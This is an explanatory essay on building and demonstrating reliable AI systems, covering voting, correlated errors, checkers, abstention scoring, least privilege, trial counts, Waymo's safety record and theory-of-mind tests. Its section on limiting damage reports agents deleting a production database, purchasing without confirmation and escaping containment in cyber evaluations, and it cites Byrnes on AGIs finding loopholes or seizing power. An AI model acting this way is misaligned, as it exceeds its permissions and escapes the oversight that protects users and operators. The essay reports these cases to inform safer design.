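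The two sets of results needn't conflict. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and software can score them. METR says agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. Research depends on earlier discussions and partly stated aims, so agents may sometimes fail because they misunderstand the task, which carrying out steps more reliably wouldn't prevent. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would keep success rates flat while ability rose. Naam's analysis is one outsider's interpretation and can't distinguish between these explanations.

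Recording every human intervention on a fixed set of real projects, and how long each one took, would show more than either source does. Duration matters as well as number because METR expects that an agent needing half as many interventions would probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure would take a person longer to fix.

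## Building a dependable system from an undependable model

Bits in a computer's memory sometimes flip by accident, but programmers can usually ignore this because the machine stores extra information and uses it to correct the errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, take this as a precedent for AI. A well-designed system might be dependable even if nobody can make the model inside it dependable. Most methods for building such a system catch scattered errors much better than mistakes the model makes every time.

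### Why identical requests can give different answers

An obvious first step is to make the model give the same answer to the same request. Results still varied when the Princeton researchers turned off the random choice among likely next words, which should have made the answers identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, explains why.

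Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to register next to such a large number. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server handles many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chips split up their sums. The numbers used to compute one person's answer therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service. This usually makes no visible difference, but if two possible next words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

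Thinking Machines sent a large Qwen3 model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the researchers made the chips add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slows the model. In a separate test with a smaller model, the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26.

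*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips, as well as batch size, change a model's responses. In reasoning models, a small rounding difference early on can lead to a different line of reasoning and affect accuracy.

Repeatable output can still be wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, and every answer was 2 or 3. Removing the variation would have made it give the same wrong number each time. Different outputs can also both be right, such as "Queens" and "New York City" as the birthplace of someone born in Queens. Repeatability is more useful for finding faults, because a developer can reproduce a failure, change one thing and see whether the failure goes away. However, a user who words the request differently may still get a different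 answer.

### Voting and shared mistakes

A system can also use the variation by asking the model several times and taking the majority answer. Suppose three components each get a task right 90% of the time, and their failures are independent. All three are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time.

Now suppose that half of each component's failures have a shared cause, such as a misleading document. On 5% of tasks all three fail together, and voting can't help. On the other 95%, each component fails about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its overall failure rate at 10%, and the majority is right 99.2% of the time. The system is right only about 94.2% of the time overall. Adding more components would barely help, because the shared failures cap the system's accuracy at 95%.

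Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write separate programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, but its cost confined it mostly to safety-critical work. People are trying it again because language models have made programs cheaper to write.

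Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The researchers ran each version on a million random cases and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of cases. But at least two versions failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent, and on two cases eight versions failed.

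Many of these failures came from the same misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The common faults appeared in programs from both universities, so shared teaching can't fully explain them.

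A majority vote among three programs would still have removed roughly 95% of the failures. The average program failed on about 700 cases in a million, while in an average group of three, at least two programs failed together on about 37. If the failures had been independent, that number would have been about one. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs.

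Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This makes voting less dependable, because a wrong answer rarely wins a majority unless many models make the same error.

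Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share an error, and this would happen most often with the best models. I doubt this explains most of the result, though, since Mehta also found several leading models failing on the same software bugs, where no answer key was involved. Copies of a single model probably share even more errors. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their separate failure rates gave the wrong estimate of how often they would all fail.

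### A million steps without an error

Voting works best on small questions with one right answer. Meyerson and colleagues took this approach as far as they could with a system called MAKER, which they tested on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Leading reasoning models working alone had usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

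MAKER makes a separate call to a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every vote on every move. Each call receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the resulting position. Ordinary software discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. The software repeats the call until one answer has three more votes than any other, then passes the new position to the next step. No call includes the whole history, so earlier mistakes and old material can't build up in the input.

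If a single answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k),

where *k* is the lead it needs. When *p* is 99%, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely.

| Accuracy of one answer | Lead needed for a 95% chance of a perfect run | Average answers per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
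| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |

Without voting, a model with 99.9% accuracy would make about a thousand mistakes over the million moves. The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at that accuracy, a task a thousand times longer would need a lead of four instead of three.

MAKER solved the puzzle without error. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and here they seem to have been nearly so. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sample steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. But a few steps in the full run were unusually difficult for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding strange answers helped with such steps. When the researchers instead used software to repair badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps.

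The result is good evidence that small errors don't have to ruin a long task, contrary to what LeCun's argument suggests. But Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve this puzzle. The puzzle also suits the method unusually well, because the researchers supplied the strategy, every step has one right answer that software can match exactly, and a few lines of text describe everything the model needs to know.

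Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find out why sales have fallen. Nobody can list the steps in advance, because each one depends on what the agent has already found. One good analyst might start with prices and another with customer complaints, so their votes would differ even though neither was wrong. If the plan leaves out the competitor that has just opened next door, voting on every later step won't correct the omission, even if it prevents every mistake in carrying out the plan.

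Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (coming up with a plan) from execution, and their main experiment tested only execution. In a preliminary experiment, agents also proposed and voted on ways to split up a task. The results were promising, but the task was multiplying large numbers, which still has one right answer. Giving each call a larger piece of work doesn't solve the problem either, because long attempts rarely match exactly, and the number of attempts needed to get enough matching votes grows exponentially with the length of the piece.

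### When an answer is cheaper to check than to produce

Finding two large prime numbers that multiply to a given number can be very hard, but multiplying them to check the answer is easy. In tasks like this, a system can generate answers until one passes a check, without needing several attempts to agree. How much this helps depends on both the checker and the model. Suppose a checker passes every right answer but also passes one wrong answer in 20. If the model is right half the time, about 95% of the answers that pass are right. If the model is right only a tenth of the time, the share falls to 69%, because many more wrong answers reach the checker.

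Testing, the usual way to check a program, can easily miss rare faults. Each program in Knight and Leveson's experiment had to pass 200 random test cases before the researchers accepted it. One fault that got through caused 607 failures when the programs were later run on a million cases. A set of 200 random cases had only about an 11% chance of exposing it.

A formal proof can cover every possible input. Someone specifies in a logical language what the program must do, and separate software checks each step of a proof that the program does it. The language model can use any method to find the proof, since the checker will reject an invalid step. But a proof can't catch mistakes in the specification. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project that tried to catch such mistakes by comparing two independently written formal specifications before anyone wrote the program. It is also hard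 to imagine a formal specification for a tactful reply to an upset customer.

Many developers therefore use a second language model as the checker. Kalai and colleagues provide some theoretical support for this by showing that, after pretraining, a model's error rate when producing text is at least roughly twice its error rate when judging whether a given text is valid, so a model may recognise a mistake it would make itself. For arbitrary facts, however, judging may be no easier. A model that has never seen someone's birthday can't distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so the checker has to look it up.

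A checker that makes the same mistakes as the model will approve them. When Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It also underrated models more accurate than itself. The researchers recommend using questions with known answers to measure the judge's error rate for each model it grades.

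A better checker uses different evidence, for example by running the program or searching a library catalogue. Pan and colleagues mention a Deloitte report for the Australian government that cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court case, apparently because of AI. A clerk could have caught both mistakes in minutes, but checking whether the report's argument was sound might have taken nearly as long as writing it.

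### Declining to answer

When there is no easy way to check an answer, a system can still pass difficult cases to a person, but only if the model indicates that it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model how confident it needs to be before answering, and penalizing wrong answers accordingly.

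Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *w* points. A model with probability *p* of being right expects *p* − *w*(1 − *p*) points if it answers. For the break-even point to be at confidence *t*, the penalty must be

w = t / (1 − t).

A threshold of 90% therefore requires a penalty of 0.9 / 0.1, or nine points. At 80% confidence, answering loses an average of one point, so the model should decline. At 95%, answering gains an average of half a point.

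A nine-point penalty for each wrong answer can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 80 right, while another declines 30, gets 68 right and gets two wrong. The first model has the higher accuracy, 80% to 68%. With the penalty, the first scores −100 and the second scores 50. A company could set the penalty from its own costs. If a wrong refund costs it nine times what a correct automatic refund saves, it should automate a refund only when the model is at least 90% confident that the refund is correct.

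Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold, so that the same model can answer more or less cautiously as the task requires. Evaluators could then vary the threshold and check whether the model's behaviour changed appropriately. Pan and colleagues would count a system as successful when it detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person. The share of cases it hands over also matters, because a system could avoid all mistakes by handing over every case.

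Declining works only if the model's confidence separates its successes from its failures. On GAIA, the confidence of the most accurate agent in the Princeton study barely did so. A model can also be confident because it has misunderstood the request. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Their theory doesn't cover this kind of error, because neither the question nor the answer shows that anything is wrong.

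### Limiting the damage

Some mistakes will get past every check, so designers also need to limit how much harm a mistake can do. Rabanser and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the result, so a designer can lower the risk by reducing the severity, without improving the model.

The main method is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. An agent that handles refunds doesn't need permission to delete customer records. If the payment software also rejects any refund over $100 and allows at most 50 a day, the agent can't pay out more than $5,000 a day, however badly it misreads its customers. Pan and colleagues recommend instructing an agent as carefully as a junior operator but restricting it "as if it were an untrusted service account".

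The limits have to be in software that the agent can't override. Instructions didn't stop Replit's assistant from deleting a production database, but denying it permission would have. Least privilege can't prevent every mistake, because an agent needs some permissions to do its job, and an agent that issues refunds can still refund the wrong customer.

The system can require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo. Something outside the model needs to enforce this too, since OpenAI's Operator made its purchase without the confirmation it was supposed to get. Too many requests make the check less useful, because someone who has approved 199 harmless actions that day may not read the next one closely. Pan and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to trust an automatic system too readily, among the causes of failure. Approval is probably best kept for payments, deletions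 and messages to people outside the company.

Rollback lets a system undo an action by restoring an earlier state, so the agent can work with less supervision. If a company has a recent backup, it may be able to restore a deleted database in an afternoon. But rollback can't make a customer forget a message or retrieve private data that a stranger has copied. In these cases, the system could prepare the action and hold it until it passes a check or a person approves it.

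The agent also needs rules for when to stop and ask for help. Pan and colleagues list endless retries and late escalation as ways agents fail. Ordinary software can count failed attempts and hand the case to a person after, say, the third, even if the agent is confident its next attempt will work. The person needs a clear record of what the agent has done, and enough time and authority to change it.

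These limits become harder to maintain when agents delegate to each other. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions in some arrangements, even when the agents completed more of their tasks. Isolation can also fail. In cyber evaluations that Pan and colleagues mention, agents affected real systems by escaping their containment or using the outside connections they had. These evaluations ran with ordinary safeguards reduced or switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often this would happen in normal use. But they show that a designer who relies on isolation has to test whether it works.

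## Stating, testing and monitoring a reliability claim

A company that has given its agent checks and limits still has to find out whether the whole system is dependable enough for the job. Engineers have long had to do this for aircraft and reactors. In September 2026, Pan and colleagues set out a programme for doing it for AI, and they think most of the established methods apply. Those methods work best when a company knows what people will use the system for, which it seldom does with a general-purpose model.

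### What a claim has to include

The statement that an assistant is 99% reliable means very little on its own. Pan and colleagues want every reliability claim to come with a definition of failure, an operational envelope and evidence. For an assistant that finds maintenance procedures for technicians, one of their examples, the definition of failure might cover any instruction that doesn't come from the current procedure. The envelope would specify the technicians, machines, document library and software. The evidence would come from tests before launch and records of use afterwards, and it would stay valid only while the conditions in the envelope stayed much the same.

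A correct answer can still count as a failure if the system reached it by unsound reasoning. Under this rule, the assistant fails if it reads an old procedure that happens to give the right bolt tension, even though no harm follows. The rule seems sensible here because the next figure it takes from that procedure may have changed, and because a log can show which document it opened. The rule is harder to apply to a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model got its answer, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge.

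They sort failures into four levels. The examples in the last column apply these to the maintenance assistant.

| Level | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Component | The model, data, search or other software gives a bad result | The search returns a procedure the company has replaced |
| 2. Operational loop | The agent skips a check, relies on old memory, retries endlessly or asks for help too late | The assistant answers without checking the revision number |
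| 3. Conduct | The agent breaks rules about permission, honesty, privacy or safety | The assistant approves a repair without authority |
| 4. Network and governance | Connected agents, or weak oversight, let failures spread | Nobody is responsible for withdrawing old procedures |

One incident can involve several levels. Pan and colleagues place Deloitte's report with invented references mainly at the first level, along with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case about an airline chatbot that gave wrong information on bereavement fares. Both also look like failures of governance, since each organisation gave a client or customer the output without an adequate check, a weakness that a better model wouldn't remove. According to Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the Air Canada case established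 that organisations are legally responsible for what their agents produce. But a British Columbia tribunal decided the case, so it doesn't settle the law elsewhere.

### One failure, from analysis to correction

Pan and colleagues describe the maintenance assistant in only a few lines, but the example is easy to trace through the rest of their programme. A technician asks how tightly to fasten the bolts on a pump. The search finds a procedure that the company replaced last month, the model presents it as current, and the technician uses the old figure. The document was relevant, the summary was accurate and the technician followed the instructions, so each part seems to have worked.

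Before launch, engineers would look for problems like this with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). For each way the system could fail, they write down the likely causes, the signs, and the controls that could prevent the failure or limit the harm. Here the cause might be that the library still contains the old procedure, or that the assistant kept an earlier answer in memory. The sign would be a revision number that doesn't match the company's register. The control could be ordinary software that compares the two numbers and blocks the answer if they differ.

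The engineers would test the assistant on typical questions and then on cases designed to make it fail. They could put both the old and new procedures in the library, withdraw a procedure without replacing it, or make the register time out. In the last two cases the assistant should decline to answer, which would count as a success. These tests would also show whether the control works, since it would give little protection if it let answers through whenever the register was down.

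After launch, the software would record each question with the document, its revision number, the model version and whether the technician overrode the answer. The engineers need the number of requests as well as the number of errors, because twelve errors in 4,000 requests is a much lower rate than ten in 1,000. Pan and colleagues suggest statistical tests that run continuously and raise an alarm when the system's behaviour changes. Such an alarm might go off in a week when the company revised hundreds of procedures.

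When a technician reports a mistake, the report goes into a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Someone finds the cause, corrects it and checks whether the correction worked. If the cause was a search index that updated only once a week, for example, updating it whenever the company withdraws a procedure would fix the problem, but telling the model to be more careful wouldn't. The correction creates a new version of the system, so the engineers have to repeat the affected tests and compare the error rates before and after. If the old rate was twelve errors in 4,000 requests and the correction made no difference, a run of 1,000 requests would be free of errors only about 5% of the time, so an error-free run would be fairly good evidence of improvement.

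Incident reports can also help other companies. Princeton University recommends a system like aviation's, where people report incidents anonymously in a standard form. Pan and colleagues warn that a collection of incidents can't give a failure rate, because it leaves out the requests that went well.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

The same calculation gives the number of tests a claim needs. If a system fails on a fraction *f* of requests, its chance of getting through *n* independent requests without a failure is (1 − f)^n. When that chance is below 5%, a clean run rules out a failure rate as high as *f* with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − f)^n = 0.05 gives

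n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 / f.

If a system has no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. A single failure increases the number of trials needed to establish the same bound by more than half.

| Success rate to demonstrate | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 300 | 470 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
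| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 470,000 |

A system that only just meets the claim will usually fail the test. With a true success rate of 99.9%, it has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A system that fails once in 10,000 requests has about a 74% chance.

The trials must also differ from each other and be typical of real use. Running one question 3,000 times shows only how the system handles that question. Even a perfect score on the 26 airline tasks in the study by Rabanser and colleagues would support a claim of only about 89% reliability, if the tasks were a random sample of customers' requests.

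Targeted tests can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose 2% of the technicians' questions concern recently changed procedures, and the company wants to show that these questions lead to a mistake on fewer than one in 2,000 of all requests. If it drew trials at random from all requests, it would need 6,000 without such a mistake. If it tested only questions about changed procedures, 120 clean trials would show a failure rate below 2.5% on them, and 2.5% of 2% is one in 2,000. This calculation depends on the 2% figure being right, and the other questions still need their own tests.

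Even with careful planning, testing is impractical at the reliability that aircraft need. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

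Engineers can't avoid impractically long tests by extrapolating from how quickly a program improves as they fix it. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on under 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aviation target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Using spare copies doesn't avoid the problem either, because they can share faults.

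Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the million years shrinks to 16 days. Some AI work is similar. An agent that closes a company's monthly accounts could practise on thousands of old ledgers in a short time, provided someone could quickly tell whether each result was right.

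Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also concludes that only claims of fairly modest reliability have scientific support. But most office work needs only modest reliability. A company can run 3,000 trials of an agent that handles refunds, so for such work, running enough trials is easier than making them resemble what customers will ask.

### What driverless cars have shown

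Driverless taxis are the best-documented example of AI restricted to limited operating conditions. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The death rate for American drivers was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show a rate no higher than that, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night. If deaths did occur, measuring the rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths over some 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars.

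Ten years later, Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the smaller of those distances. It collected most of this evidence while carrying passengers. Waymo describes the figures as "retrospective validation" and says it uses a safety case, a structured argument that combines several kinds of evidence, to judge whether its cars are ready.

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), the 95% corresponds to 55 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo had about three and human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Clubic adds that Waymo still doesn't have enough miles to report deaths separately.

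An independent study supports the general result. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an American institute for road safety research, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police than human drivers did. Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in almost 50 million miles. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but its cars drove only about 555,000 miles there. At the human rate for all four cities in the study, drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would have changed the comparison substantially.

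These results apply to the envelope, not to driving in general. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, covers cities with almost no snow and doesn't adjust for the time of day.

Crash figures also depend on what counts as a crash. Companies have to report even minor contact, and the institute's researchers judged that drivers would normally have reported only 22% of 736 such incidents. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so it is hard to calculate a rate for its competitors. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, criticises such overall figures because they can give too little weight to unusual cases,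 traffic jams and minor incidents.

Older records show that failure counts are easy to misread. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements (occasions when a test car left self-driving mode) on Californian roads between 2017 and 2019. Waymo had the most, 224, but the fewest per mile, while Zoox had 58 but a rate per mile about seven times Waymo's. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month. But its monthly counts varied more than independent events would, and once the researchers allowed for this, they couldn't rule out a constant rate. They concluded that the honest response was to keep monitoring rather than report progress.

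### When nobody can list the uses

The 3/*n* rule requires trials that resemble future use. Waymo can list the streets its cars drive on, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything its customers will ask, so nobody can say what 3,000 typical trials would be. Last year's requests are an imperfect guide, because people try new things as models improve.

Any change to the system can also make earlier evidence out of date. Pan and colleagues want companies to record each change of prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. Engineers can often trace which parts of a conventional program a change will affect, but a new version of a language model could alter any answer, so a careful company would have to retest everything. With monthly model updates, supporting a claim of 99.9% reliability would take 36,000 clean trials a year. The company could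 skip some of these if it knew that updates never reduced reliability, but Princeton University reports that newer models aren't always more reliable than the ones they replace.

Waymo's 271 million miles presumably cover many versions of its software too, and adding those miles together makes sense only if later versions are no worse than earlier ones. The problem is harder for an agent that learns as it works, because it also changes between updates. Pan and colleagues would treat each lasting change a system makes to itself as a new version, with independent tests and a person's approval for important changes. That is prudent, but it would slow the learning that makes such an agent useful.

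Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, sees a more basic difficulty. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he describes how former colleagues built a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, which had to work in the sun's outer atmosphere on the first attempt. High-reliability engineers know exactly what a device has to do and in what conditions, and they have a detailed model of how it works. They design tests that produce many measurements to compare with that model, because a mismatch can reveal a problem even when the device passes the test.

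Byrnes can't see how anyone would do this for an AGI that founds and runs a company. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run its cloud computing business, because no such business existed. Byrnes still thinks engineers will need these practices, because if AGIs ever had the chance to take power irreversibly, they would have to behave well the first time. He suspects the specification would have to describe an AGI's motives rather than its actions, but says he doesn't know how to write or test one.

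One answer is to specify only what the system must never do. Byrnes replies that a capable AGI would find loopholes in literal rules, and that if engineers could make it follow the spirit of a rule, they wouldn't need a long list of rules. His reply is less convincing for limits that other software enforces. The $100 refund limit from the previous section doesn't depend on the agent's interpretation, although a very capable agent might find a way around it. A commenter on the post mentioned Nancy Leveson's work on industrial accidents, in which engineers specify the outcomes they want to prevent and the conditions that make them possible.

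Byrnes also distinguishes reliability from robustness. A car might work 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track and hardly ever in cold rain. He is willing to believe that developers can make a language model 99.99% reliable at a particular job in a particular situation. But he points out that, despite years of work, users can still trick every model into breaking its rules.

Pan and colleagues are much more confident that engineering methods transfer, and they are probably right for something like the maintenance assistant. But their three worked cases concern test cars, an image classifier and a simulated perception system for driving, none of which is a language-model agent. They acknowledge that most studies of agents use simulated tasks or artificial faults, and that nobody has measured how much the controls they recommend reduce failures in the field. Their programme can support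 separate claims about many jobs, but it can't show that a model will be dependable at a job nobody has tested. The ability to take on unfamiliar work is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

### Whether a person reviews the output

Princeton University researchers distinguish augmentation, in which a person approves the output before it takes effect, from automation, in which nobody does. Suppose a company can tolerate one mistake in 1,000 requests. An agent working alone then has to succeed 99.9% of the time, which takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake to show. If a reviewer catches nine mistakes out of ten, the agent needs only 99%, or 300 trials. If the reviewer catches half, the agent needs 99.8%, or 1,500 trials. So the company also has to measure how many mistakes the reviewer catches, perhaps by mixing known mistakes in with real answers.

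How many mistakes a reviewer catches depends partly on what the reviewer can see. The technician at the pump, acting as a reviewer, accepted the old procedure because nothing about it looked wrong. If the screen had shown the procedure's revision number beside the current one, the technician could have caught the mistake.

Pan and colleagues recommend starting with tasks that need a person's confirmation, such as finding records of similar faults, and requiring approval for irreversible actions until the controls have worked in the field. Reviewing answers also produces evidence, since a team that checks 100 a day will have checked 3,000 in 30 days. But its records will include only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The Californian road tests had the same limitation, because a count of disengagements leaves out dangerous moments when the car stayed in self-driving mode.

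## What written tests of social knowledge show

Social misunderstandings are harder to count than wrong refunds, because people may disagree about whether a reply was rude, or never mention that it was. Researchers have therefore relied heavily on written tests, in which they describe a situation and compare the model's answer with one that people settled on beforehand. The best models do very well on many of these tests, but some of the comparisons with people are less direct than they seem.

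### False beliefs

The classic test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back? She doesn't know that Anne moved it, so the right answer is the basket. To get this right, you have to keep what Sally believes separate from what you know.

According to *ToMBench* (2024), Kosinski and another team found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did remarkably well on such tasks, which suggested that theory of mind had emerged in language models without specific training. The same year, Ullman showed that small changes to the stories could change the results. If Anne's box is made of glass, Sally can see the marble when she returns and should go to the box, but a system that had only learned the usual pattern would still say the basket. *FANToM* (2023)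 cites Ullman's work as evidence that models didn't reason about minds robustly. *ToMBench* raises the same doubt by mentioning Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared models with people. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) list that study among several that reported theory of mind at or above human level, but object that all of these studies relied on passive question answering.

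Leading models no longer have much trouble with simple questions about what someone knows. GPT-5 answered 98.5% of such questions correctly in a set of more than a thousand short stories. On a 2026 test that included harder questions about people's unstated beliefs, intentions and feelings, five leading models averaged 80.6% and a small group of people averaged 81.5%.

Researchers keep finding versions of these tests that are harder for models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes one test on which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, both from 2024, did only slightly better than chance. In another, models playing a role stated their thoughts before each remark, and even strong models did worse than people, particularly at understanding false beliefs.

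### From what Mary knows to what Mary does

The story of Mary and the mouldy crisps, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as a sample question, also appears in *SimpleToM*, a test by Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024). Gu and colleagues first ask whether Mary knows about the mould inside the can. They then ask whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould when she gets to the cashier and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable.

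Gu and colleagues' 1,147 stories cover ten everyday situations in which one person is unaware of something, such as a hidden flaw in a second-hand item. Language models wrote the stories, and the researchers kept only those that three trained reviewers all judged valid. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", which could alert a model that someone's knowledge matters. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

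| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o's 15.3% is far worse than guessing, so it must usually have made the same mistake. It seems to have judged people as if they knew what the reader knows. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. When asked what the neighbour would do, GPT-4o reasoned step by step that a neighbour who knew or suspected there was a snake would keep away and call animal control. Its reasoning left out that the neighbour had no way of knowing about the snake.

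Part of the problem may be the wording of the last question. "Was that reasonable?" can mean "was it sensible, given what she knew?" or "was it a good idea?", and buying mouldy crisps isn't a good idea. But asking what someone will do next is much less ambiguous, and most models did poorly on that too. Gu and colleagues report that people were more consistent across the three questions.

The models could often tell what a person knew but failed to use this when predicting or judging behaviour. When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what the person knew, its score rose from 67% to 97% on predicting behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judging it. The same reminder raised GPT-4o's score on judging behaviour only to 42%. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state hardly helped. This is a problem for developers, because a specific reminder requires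 someone to know in advance whose knowledge matters.

GPT-5 is the newest model in the study, so later models may do better. Newer models don't always score higher, though. GPT-5 did worse on both of the harder questions than o1-preview, which OpenAI released about a year earlier. The stories have been public since 2024. If GPT-5 was trained on them, that could have inflated its scores, but it can't explain why some scores were so low.

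### Predicting what people find appropriate

The strongest evidence that models have social knowledge comes from *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. They asked 555 Americans to rate how appropriate the behaviour was in 50 of these scenarios, from 0 to 9, so each scenario received about 40 ratings. They then asked models to predict each scenario's average rating.

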